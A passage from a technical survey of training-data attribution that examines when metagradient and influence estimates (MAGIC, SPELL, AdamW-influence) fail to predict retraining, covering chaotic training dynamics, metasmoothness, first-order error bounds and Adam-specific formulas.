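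The two objectives diverge so much because the rows of $Y$ have very different lengths. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the longest row was hundreds of millions of times as long as the shortest, and the longest quarter of the rows made up 99.2% of the matrix's total squared length. With 500 replays, MAGE reconstructed the matrix with an error of 0.0045, but its average error per row was 0.447. MAGE's LDS was 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the longest rows and 0.35 for the quarter with the shortest, compared with 0.76 and 0.59 for SPELL.

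Short rows can be predicted, since the full metagradient had an LDS of 0.88 for the shortest quarter. A user can also identify them in advance. Ranking the queries by the length of their gradients gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of their rows, with a Spearman correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories. The query gradients take little compute once training is over, so a user can check how uneven the rows are likely to be before choosing between MAGE and SPELL.

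## Why can the derivative of a long run fail to predict retraining?

The metagradient gives the exact effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example is a much larger change. This hardly mattered in the tests by Ilyas and Engstrom, where MAGIC predicted retraining almost perfectly. It can matter a great deal in longer or less smooth runs, because training may greatly magnify a small difference between two runs or send them to different minima.

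### How displacements grow

In the unrolled formula, an SGD step enlarges a displacement only along directions where the factor $1 - \eta_t\lambda$ has an absolute value above 1, which happens when the curvature $\lambda$ is negative or greater than $2/\eta_t$. Lowering the learning rate can prevent this growth when the curvature is positive, but not when it is negative. If the curvature is 21 and the learning rate is 0.1, the factor is $-1.1$, so the displacement changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. Halving the learning rate changes the factor to $-0.05$, which removes nearly all of the displacement in one step. If the curvature is $-0.5$, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.05, which multiplies the displacement by 131 over 100 steps. Halving the learning rate lowers the factor to 1.025, but training then takes about 200 steps to get equally far, which multiplies the displacement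 by 140.

Growth compounds, so even a very low rate matters in a long run. At 0.1% per step, a displacement nearly triples in 1,000 steps and grows by a factor of about ten trillion in 30,000. Networks can have much stronger negative curvature than is needed for that rate. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports an eigenvalue of about $-5$ for a ResNet image classifier with an initial learning rate of 0.1. At that learning rate, one step would lengthen a displacement along the corresponding eigenvector by half. However, the eigenvector changes as the parameters move, so a displacement need not keep growing at that rate.

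Curvature near $2/\eta$ is also common. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that gradient descent on neural networks typically runs at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature is close to $2/\eta$. The factor is then close to $-1$, so a displacement changes sign at each step without dying out. If the curvature is 1% above $2/\eta$, the factor is $-1.02$ and the displacement grows sevenfold in 100 steps. In real training, a large displacement moves the second run to regions with different curvature, which can stop the growth. This can't limit growth in the unrolled product, which takes every Hessian from the original run.

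### A run with two minima

A model with one parameter shows how the derivative can be exact and still predict retraining incorrectly. Let the loss be $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which has gradient $\theta^3 - \theta$ and curvature $3\theta^2 - 1$. The loss has minima at $-1$ and $+1$ and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is $-1$. A run that starts at 0.01 with a small learning rate moves away from 0 slowly at first, speeds up, and settles at $+1$.

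The sensitivity of this run to its starting point is the product of the factors $1 - \eta(3\theta_t^2 - 1)$. Moving the start forward by the length of the first step puts the run one step ahead from then on. For small steps, the sensitivity is therefore the length of the current step divided by that of the first step, which is the ratio of the two gradients. The gradient has size 0.01 at the start and reaches a maximum of 0.385 at $\theta = 0.577$, where the curvature changes from negative to positive. The sensitivity thus peaks near 38, then falls toward zero with the gradient as the run approaches the minimum.

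If the start moves by $-0.02$, to $-0.01$, the new run mirrors the old one and ends at $-1$. The table compares the actual displacement with the first-order prediction, which is $-0.02$ times the sensitivity. With a learning rate of 0.01, the last row corresponds to 1,000 steps.

| Sum of learning rates | $\theta$, original run | Sensitivity | Predicted displacement | Actual displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
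| 0 | 0.010 | 1 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 7.3 | −0.147 | −0.147 |
| 4 | 0.479 | 36.9 | −0.738 | −0.958 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 5.6 | −0.112 | −1.941 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.002 | −0.00004 | −2.000 |

Leaving out one example at the first step could cause such a move. For a query with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2$, the loss would rise from 0.5 to 4.5, an influence of $+4$, but the estimate would be practically zero. The calculation is correct, but the final parameter is $+1$ for every small positive start and $-1$ for every small negative one. Its graph is therefore flat except for a jump at zero, and the slope at 0.01 contains no information about the jump. If the start moves by only $-0.005$, the run still ends at $+1$ and the estimate of zero is correct.

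Stopping training earlier can instead make the predicted change too large. When the learning rates add up to 4, the sensitivity is 36.9, so moving the start by $+0.04$ should move the parameter by 1.48. It moves by only 0.46, because the second run has nearly reached the minimum and slowed down.

### Chaotic gradients

This kind of sensitivity arises whenever a calculation repeatedly updates a state. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. For SGD, the Jacobian is $\mathbf{I} - \eta H$. If its largest eigenvalue typically exceeds 1 in magnitude, the derivative tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a chaotic system, tiny changes to the starting state lead to very different later states.

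In one experiment, Metz and colleagues differentiated through the training of a small network on MNIST. A second network, a "learned optimizer", computed the parameter updates. They varied the optimizer's parameters along a line and used a fixed batch, so training had no randomness. After a few updates, the average training loss was a smooth function of the optimizer's parameters. After more updates, smooth stretches alternated with jagged ones, where the variance of the gradient over small random perturbations grew exponentially with the length of training. They chose the line's starting point and direction from ten candidates to show the instability clearly, and many random directions gave smooth curves.

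They illustrate the consequence by adding a sine wave of height 0.1 to a shallow parabola. If the wave is $0.1\sin(100x)$, its slope can be as steep as 10, but it never adds more than 0.2 to the change between two points. Following the tangent for a distance of 1 could therefore predict a change of 10 that never happens. A faster wave is steeper but no higher. Similarly, an example can have an enormous metagradient even if removing it would have only a modest effect.

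Two common ways to control large gradients are to shorten the backward pass and to clip the gradient, which limits its size. Both change the quantity being estimated. In a simulated walking task, Metz and colleagues found that shortening the backward pass worked only for a narrow range of lengths, and that no clipping setting worked. They suggest estimating the gradient from the function's values at many nearby points, which averages over the waves. For data attribution, the closest equivalent is to compare models retrained on many random subsets of the data, which takes a lot of compute.

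### How easily training runs diverge

Ordinary training runs can diverge from each other after very small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it at some point in the run and slightly changed the copy's parameters. They trained both networks to the end with the same batches and random choices. One kind of change was the gradient of an extra batch, scaled to a chosen size. This resembles how adding or removing data would shift the parameters.

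They judged whether two trained networks had reached the same low-loss region by measuring the loss barrier between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which the training loss, along the straight line between the two sets of parameters, exceeds a linear interpolation between the two final losses. In the one-parameter example, the barrier between the two minima is 0.25, the height of the ridge.

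Kwok and colleagues found that a change about 0.01% as large as the weights reliably produced a large barrier when made at the start of training. Even changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced a barrier. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the two networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found more agreement.

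Stability also depended on the architecture and training settings. Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a longer warm-up (the period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually) made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Even with the wider network and a warm-up ten times as long, changes at initialization still produced barriers. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but additional pre-training did not always help. On two of five language tasks, BERT models fine-tuned from the end of pre-training had larger barriers than those fine-tuned from earlier checkpoints.

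Kwok and colleagues found that neither the barrier nor the distance between the networks grew exponentially, so a simple exponential account of divergence does not fit their measurements. The curves for initial changes of different sizes also nearly coincided. A prediction from the derivative doubles when the initial change doubles, so it could not fit all of these curves.

### Fading predictions

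Schioppa and colleagues did observe exponential divergence, under different conditions. They first prove an upper bound. Suppose that one run adds an extra loss term with weight $\varepsilon$ at every step, and let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the learning rates. If the parameters stay in a bounded region, the distance between the runs is at most

$$C\varepsilon\Lambda\left(1 + e^{2A\Lambda}\right),$$

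where $C$ limits the size of the extra gradient and $A$ limits the slope and curvature of the loss. With $A = 1$ and $\Lambda = 10$, the exponential is about 485 million.

The bound alone does not establish Schioppa and colleagues' conclusion that the first-order approximation becomes unreliable in long runs. The bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so for a run of any fixed length, a small enough change in weight keeps the two runs close. Real runs might also stay far below the bound.

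They therefore measured the distance directly, for BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. From a partly trained model, they continued training with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping all the random choices the same. The distance between the two runs grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the natural logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of learning rate summed over steps. At BERT's learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this would multiply the distance by 1.3 to 3.7 every 1,000 steps.

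The growth rate depended on $\varepsilon$, which is further evidence against a first-order response. In such a response, doubling $\varepsilon$ would double every distance but leave the growth rate unchanged. Kwok and colleagues got different results, possibly because they changed the parameters only once, while Schioppa and colleagues changed the loss at every step.

In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested how long influence scores stay accurate. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training from the same checkpoint, subtracting a hundredth of that example's loss at every step. At each step, they correlated the 512 changes in test loss with scores computed at the starting checkpoint. They repeated this with nine selections of examples.

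For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with the changes after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation with TracIn scores peaked at about 0.3 and fell more slowly. Training BERT with SGD instead of Adam also slowed the decline. With conjugate gradients, which assumes positive curvature, the correlation for the inverse-Hessian scores stayed around zero throughout. After Schioppa and colleagues switched to a solver without that assumption, these scores followed the same pattern of early correlation and decline.

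These results show how quickly a score from one checkpoint goes out of date, but they do not test the unrolled derivative, which would also use the gradients and Hessians of the continued run. Schioppa and colleagues recommend using checkpoint scores only for short interventions, such as correcting a wrong prediction. They relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples with the same label. For the ResNet, the success rate improved by only about 2%.

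### Metasmoothness

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally of little use for improving training. They looked for procedures whose derivative changes slowly as the training settings change, a property they call metasmoothness. To measure it in a direction $v$, one trains three models, with settings $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$, and compares the slope between the first two with the slope between the last two:

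$$S = \frac{1}{h}\left|\frac{f(z+2hv)-f(z+hv)}{h} - \frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h}\right|.$$

A small $S$ means that the function is smooth. In the two-minimum example, starting at 0.01, $-0.01$ and $-0.03$ leads to final parameters of $1$, $-1$ and $-1$. With $h = 0.02$, the slopes between successive starting points have sizes 100 and 0, so $S$ is 5,000. The derivative at 0.01 is zero, so it does not reveal the nearby jump from $1$ to $-1$.

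A value of $S$ is hard to interpret on its own and depends on the query. For most comparisons, Engstrom and colleagues therefore use a score based on the final parameters, which ranges from $-1$ to $1$ and is higher when training is smoother. Each parameter counts as $+1$ if it moves in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third, and as $-1$ if it reverses. The score averages these values, weighted by the size of each parameter's change from the first model to the third. Suppose three parameters change by $+0.3$ then $+0.3$, by $+0.2$ then $-0.1$, and by $-0.1$ then $-0.2$. The weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 1, and only the second parameter reverses, so the score is $0.6 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8$.

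Engstrom and colleagues used this score to compare ways of training ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with the pixels of 1,000 training images as the settings. Three choices consistently made training smoother: widening the network, scaling down its final outputs, and placing batch normalization (a layer that rescales the network's internal values) before each non-linear function instead of after it. Batch size also affected smoothness. The smoothest procedures were almost as accurate as the best ones. The smoother the procedure, the more they could change the validation loss by following the metagradient. But these tests varied pixels in a random direction, so a high score does not guarantee that removing an example is a small enough change for the derivative to predict its effect.

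Adam needs a separate adjustment. It divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. At $v = 10^{-12}$ the derivative is 500,000, and adding a damping constant of $10^{-6}$ inside the root reduces it to 500.

Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and differentiating only the rest of the run. They found this was enough to make training smooth, which fits the rapid early gain in stability that Kwok and colleagues measured. But the data used in those first steps receives no scores.

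### Language models learning arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC in a harder setting, on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters trained from scratch. The training data mixed web text with synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, separate facts such as $88 \times 2 = 176$, verbal procedures and code traces. Each of the 200 test problems required an addition followed by a multiplication, a combination that appeared nowhere in the training data. An 86-million-parameter model solved 189 of them, and the main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 by a third of the way through training. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none. The query loss was the loss on the answers to these problems, and MAGIC scored the training data in blocks of 512 tokens.

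Differentiating the whole run of an 86-million-parameter model failed numerically. The vector that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, while a 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. By the end, 44.7% of the block scores were infinite or undefined, and the largest finite score was $5.5 \times 10^{30}$.

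Lee and colleagues then repeated one run exactly and clipped the vector during the backward pass. All the scores became finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Neither LDS was distinguishable from chance, which would take a rank correlation of about 0.6 with 12 retrained subsets per seed. The test could therefore easily have missed moderate accuracy, but it does rule out an LDS close to the near-perfect values MAGIC had achieved elsewhere.

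Short parts of training gave much better results. In each of four windows, Lee and colleagues continued the 152-million-parameter model from a checkpoint for 100 steps on new data and differentiated only those steps. They then removed 1% of the blocks at random, retrained from the same checkpoint, and repeated this 48 times for each window. The table gives the LDS over eight queries:

| Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over queries |
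|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The predicted changes in loss are small in these windows. The typical effect of removing 1% of the blocks was 0.08% of the loss in the first window and about 1.1% in the last two. In the windows that Lee and colleagues checked, the number of problems solved changed by at most a few, so the scores do not directly explain the later jump in accuracy.

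For the 86-million-parameter models, the predictions can lose all their accuracy within 400 steps. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and $-0.08$ for 400. If the vector grew as fast in these windows as in the full run, it would be only five to seven times larger after 400 steps. The predictions therefore failed long before the numbers became too large to store.

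Batch size may matter as well. The LDS was at least 0.90 with 512 blocks per step and 0.08 with 64. But all the 512-block windows lasted only 25 steps, and at a fixed amount of data, smaller batches mean more steps, so Lee and colleagues do not name either batch size or the number of steps as the main cause. Batch size cannot explain the decline in LDS from 100 to 400 steps, because it was fixed at 256 blocks per step, but the longer windows also processed more data. Most configurations used one seed, and all four 152-million-parameter windows came from the same run.

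A gradient dot product computed at the start of each window predicted retraining far less accurately than MAGIC. On six windows, its LDS was between $-0.08$ and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retrained models. Its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful seemed sensible but did not predict retraining. The dot product omits the Hessian factors, AdamW's rescaling of updates and the movement of the parameters during the window, so we cannot tell from this comparison which omission caused the poor predictions. Lee and colleagues had also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar, but SOURCE exceeded its 24-hour limit and they did not complete the TrackStar comparison.

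### Individual blocks and whole formats

Even an accurate ranking of blocks applied only to the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows with a different batch size, optimiser or damping constant, the rank correlations were between $-0.01$ and 0.09. The formats behaved more consistently. In the window where the skill first appeared, worked examples and separate facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Individual blocks in these formats therefore had strong effects in both directions, and their average effect was close to zero.

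Lee and colleagues therefore tested the formats' overall value by deleting each one and training for eight epochs with three seeds. Deleting worked examples reduced the number of problems solved to zero, compared with 148 after deleting random blocks. The models solved 126 without separate facts, 139 without code traces, and 144 without verbal procedures. The four formats ranked in the same order as they did by share of the most helpful blocks. But the test problems used the worked-example format, so deleting it removed practice in the layout of the answers as well as in arithmetic. Deleting web text raised the number solved to 163, perhaps only because the remaining data had a higher proportion of arithmetic.

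Pre-training also mattered. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, a model pre-trained on code solved 130 problems and one pre-trained on web text solved 26. MAGIC had an LDS above 0.99 for a short window in each arithmetic phase, but those scores cover only the data in that window and don't measure the influence of the earlier code.

### Why MAGIC's original tests went better

MAGIC's original near-perfect scores for ResNet-9 and Gemma-2B came from removing 1% of the data. Lee and colleagues also removed 1% in their windows, so the size of the removal does not explain why the longer windows failed. Gemma-2B started from pre-trained parameters, where training is usually more stable. ResNet-9 started from random parameters, and its 12 epochs would take between 600 and 2,400 steps at the batch sizes that Engstrom and colleagues compared. MAGIC failed on the language model at only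 400 steps, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the failure.

The training procedure is a more likely reason. Ilyas and Engstrom restrict MAGIC to smooth training procedures and warn that many standard ones are not smooth. Lee and colleagues tried to make their full runs more stable, but a damping constant of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$ stopped the model from learning arithmetic. The model still learned arithmetic when they clipped the gradients during training or switched to Muon, another optimiser, but no setting they tried produced both that skill and stable scores for the full run. MAGIC's original scores are therefore good evidence for smooth training and fine-tuning, but not for ordinary pre-training. Neither paper tests a full pre-training run of a language model shown to be metasmooth, which would help to separate the effect of length from that of the training procedure.

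## How large is the first-order error, and what governs it?

A first-order estimate uses the curvature along the original run, but removing the example would change that curvature slightly. The resulting error is small at any one step, but it becomes large when it builds up over many steps or when later training amplifies it. Its size therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps the estimate covers, as well as on the example. An estimate can also match retraining poorly because its formula describes a different training process from the one that produced the model, as when a formula for SGD is applied to a model trained with Adam.

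### How the error builds up

Suppose that a run skips example $z$ at step $s$. Let $\delta_t$ be the true displacement between the two runs at step $t$, and $\hat\delta_t$ the estimate from the unrolled formula. The two are equal right after the skip. From then on both runs use the same batches, so if $L_t$ is the average loss on batch $t$,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t\left[\nabla L_t(\theta_t+\delta_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\right].$$

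The unrolled formula replaces the difference in brackets with $H_t\delta_t$. Let $R_t$ be the part that this leaves out, and let $\rho$ limit how fast the Hessian changes, so that moving the parameters by a distance $x$ changes it by at most $\rho x$. A fraction $u$ of the way along $\delta_t$, the Hessian differs from $H_t$ by at most $\rho u\|\delta_t\|$. Averaging this from $u=0$ to $u=1$ and multiplying by the length of $\delta_t$ gives

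$$\|R_t\| \le \frac{\rho}{2}\|\delta_t\|^2.$$

The true displacement is then

$$\delta_{t+1} = (\mathbf{I}-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t - \eta_t R_t,$$

and subtracting the recurrence for $\hat\delta_t$ leaves the error $e_t = \delta_t - \hat\delta_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = (\mathbf{I}-\eta_t H_t)\,e_t - \eta_t R_t.$$

Each step adds a new error of at most $\eta_t\rho\|\delta_t\|^2/2$. It also carries the old errors forward, and they shrink in a valley or grow on a ridge just as the displacement does. (Converting the final displacement into a change in query loss adds one more error, from the curvature of the query loss.)

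Let $d$ be the length of the displacement right after the skip, and suppose that later steps neither shrink nor enlarge it. After $K$ steps the error is at most $\eta K\rho d^2/2$, or $\eta K\rho d/2$ relative to the displacement. Since $d$ is the learning rate times the example's gradient divided by the batch size $B$, this relative bound is proportional to $\eta^2K/B$. Halving the learning rate reduces the bound to a quarter over the same number of steps, or to a half if training takes twice as many steps.

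Curvature considerably affects how large the error can be. The table gives the largest possible error as a share of the estimated displacement, for a learning rate of 0.01, $\rho = 1$ and $d = 0.001$. It assumes equal curvature in every direction and uses the estimated displacement to calculate each remainder.

| Curvature | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
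| 0 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| −1 | 0.08% | 7% | over 1,000% |

With positive curvature, the relative error levels off because the displacement soon becomes too small to cause new errors. With negative curvature, the displacement grows by 1% per step, and the remainders, which depend on its square, grow by about 2%. As a result, even an exact derivative that predicts retraining very well after 100 steps may be useless after 1,000.

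### Bounds for convex and non-convex losses

Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error of the unrolled formula. For the convex case, suppose that the curvature always lies between two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ in every direction, and that the learning rate is at most $1/b$. Define

$$h(c) = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\|\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)\|\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_t c),$$

which is the length the final displacement would have if the curvature were $c$ throughout. Their bound on the error is

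$$\|e_T\| \le \sqrt{2\left(h(a)^2 + h(b)^2\right)}.$$

The bound shrinks as training continues, but it is not tight. Hara and colleagues also show that the true displacement is never longer than $h(a)$, so estimating zero for every example would have an error of at most $h(a)$. The bound on the unrolled formula's error is always more than $\sqrt{2}\,h(a)$. In the three-step run of the second section, where the curvature is 1, the bound is 0.162, the true displacement is 0.081, and the formula has no error.

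The bound is so loose because it depends only on the maximum lengths of the true and estimated displacements, not on how similar the two runs' Hessians are. The published proof also assumes that the two displacements do not point too far in opposite directions. Without that assumption, adding their maximum lengths still gives a bound of $2h(a)$.

The non-convex bound does use the rate at which the Hessian changes. It applies to a run of $T$ steps with a constant learning rate on the order of $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, gradients no longer than $G$ and curvature no greater than $\Lambda$ in size:

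$$\|e_T\| \le e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt{T})}\,\frac{\gamma^2 T G^2\rho}{\Lambda}.$$

The bound is exponential because the proof allows every step to multiply the size of the error by $1+\eta\Lambda$. In Hara and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 12,500 steps, these factors would compound to about $10^{265}$ even with $\Lambda = 1$. The proof also allows the two runs to drift apart by as much as $2\eta GT$, the distance they would reach by moving in opposite directions by the maximum amount at every step. The bound doesn't use the fact that the runs differ by only one example in one batch, so it is no smaller for an example in a batch of 1,000 than for one in a batch of 10.

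The bound does not apply to ReLU networks, because no finite $\rho$ exists for them. The formula still ranked examples moderately well in Hara and colleagues' small ReLU networks, so it can be useful without the bound's guarantee. The size of the error in a real run has to be measured.

### Wrong targets and poor estimates

Measuring the error requires a reference value for the same quantity that the method estimates. Li and colleagues use "specification mismatch" for cases where two methods define influence differently, and reserve "approximation error" for the gap between an estimate and the exact value of the quantity it is meant to estimate.

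To separate the two, they trained a logistic regression on 20,000 Fashion-MNIST images until it reached its unique optimum. They then ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, changing one part of the definition at a time. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings:

| Part that differs | Definitions compared | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss; margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.747 |
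| Behaviour | Query loss; raw output for one class | 0.408 |
| Change to the example | Removal; extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Change to the example | Removal; extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step; five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step; re-optimising (inverse Hessian) | 0.043 |

A gradient dot product and an influence function can thus rank training examples in unrelated ways even on a convex problem, where local minima can't be the cause. Testing one method against the quantity the other estimates would make it appear to fail, even if it estimated its own quantity perfectly. If two methods define influence the same way and still disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

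Li and colleagues then kept the definition fixed and moved further from the point of linearisation. They compared the first-order effect of a gradient step with its exact effect for step sizes from 0.01 to 1. When the behaviour was the query loss or the margin, the rankings agreed less as the step size grew. They continued to agree for the raw output, which is linear in the parameters in logistic regression, so it has no curvature. For re-optimisation, the inverse-Hessian estimate became less accurate as the extra weight on the example rose from 0.00001 to 0.1. Both results match the derivation above, in which the error depends on curvature and on the square of the distance moved.

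The same experiment is harder to interpret for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Removing an image and giving it extra weight produced nearly unrelated rankings, with a tau of −0.05 or 0.06 depending on the weight. The signs of the two effects matched for at most 11% of the training images, whereas unrelated signs would match about half the time. A shift common to every image would explain this better than the difference between removing and reweighting. Training an unconverged network further would cause such a shift.

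### Why Adam needs its own formula

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues divide the total error into three parts. Configuration error arises when the formula does not match details of the real training procedure, such as the optimiser, batches or learning rate schedule. Algorithm error comes from approximations such as the first-order expansion. System error comes from rounding and from GPUs whose results vary between runs, and it also affects the retrained models.

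A training log supplies the batches and learning rates, so the optimiser is the main configuration problem. Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. If $g_t$ is the batch gradient, the update is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),$$

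$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta_t\left(\lambda\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\right).$$

Every operation applies to each parameter separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly older values fade from the averages, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages scaled up to correct for starting at zero.

Under SGD, leaving out an example removes its gradient from one update and affects later updates only through the changed parameters. Under AdamW, an example's gradient also persists in $m$ and $v$, so leaving it out changes later updates directly as well. AdamW also divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so a larger gradient does not produce a proportionally larger update.

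The SGD formula can predict the wrong direction for an example's effect after only two steps of Adam. Consider one parameter whose gradients do not depend on its value, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. The batch gradient is 2 at the first step, where the example contributes half of it, and 1 at the second. Leaving out the example does not change Adam's first step, which has the same length whatever the size of the gradient. At the second step, the example's gradient is still in $v$ and shortens the step from 0.0100 to 0.0094, so the parameter ends 0.0006 lower without the example. The SGD formula predicts that it would end 0.01 higher, because under SGD a smaller gradient makes the first step shorter.

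### AdamW-influence

Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence tracks changes in the parameters and both running averages together. It multiplies the example's gradient at step $s$ by $1-c$, so that $c=0$ is the original run and $c=1$ removes the example from that step. A dot marks a derivative with respect to $c$ at $c=0$. The batch gradient changes by

$$\dot g_s = -\frac{1}{B}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s), \qquad \dot g_t = H_t\dot\theta_t \quad\text{for } t>s.$$

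After step $s$, the gradient changes only because the parameters have moved. These changes enter the running averages,

$$\dot m_t = \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(\dot g_t - \dot m_{t-1}), \qquad \dot v_t = \dot v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(2g_t\,\dot g_t - \dot v_{t-1}),$$

and the averages in turn change the parameters:

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} - \dot\theta_t = -\eta_t\left(\lambda\dot\theta_t + \frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}} - \frac{\hat m_t\,\dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t})^2}\right).$$

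The final $\dot\theta_T$ is the estimated displacement, and its dot product with the query gradient is the influence. In the two-step example, AdamW-influence predicts that the parameter would end 0.0007 lower, close to the true 0.0006.

MAGIC also differentiates through Adam's running averages, but it needs a separate backward pass for every query. AdamW-influence produces one vector per training example that serves all queries, as do the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues. Both methods have the weakness of replacing the Hessian with a sum of gradient outer products. The main matrix in AdamW-influence is three times as wide as the one for SGD, so the backward calculation takes three times as much memory and computation.

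Larger models need a further shortcut, so Deng and colleagues keep a random subset of the parameters and ignore the rest. They chose this over a random projection, which would mix together parameters that Adam scales separately. For language models, they average the scores from ten such subsets.

### How well AdamW-influence predicted retraining

Deng and colleagues measured trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects for 200 training examples in each MNIST network and 50 in each language model. They continued the pre-training of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on instructions. The table gives Spearman correlations between the estimated and measured effects:

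| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-6}$ | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
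| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row. A reverse test supports the explanation that it did better because it matched the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

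The relative gains are a poor guide to accuracy. The largest, 500%, is for the convolutional network at $10^{-3}$, where the correlation rose from 0.015 to 0.090. Even after that gain, the estimated ranks account for less than 1% of the variation in the true ranks. The Llama correlation at the highest learning rate rose by 77%, but the estimates still account for only about 8% of the variation. For GPT-2 at $10^{-4}$, a 97% gain raises that share from 14% to 54%, a large enough improvement to matter to anyone using the ranking.

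All these runs were also very short. The data and batch sizes imply 78 steps for the MNIST networks, 48 for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. The Llama schedule specified 100 warm-up steps, so training would have ended before the learning rate reached its full value. The correlation of 0.948 comes from an MNIST network that had hardly begun to learn. It was trained at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so each parameter would have changed by less than about 0.0001 over the whole run.

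### The effects of learning rate and horizon

In the GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of training steps made influence estimates much less accurate at the higher learning rate but only slightly less accurate at the lower one. Deng and colleagues trained for 48 steps on 512 blocks of 256 tokens, or for 96 steps on 1,024 blocks. The longer run lowered the correlation for AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$.

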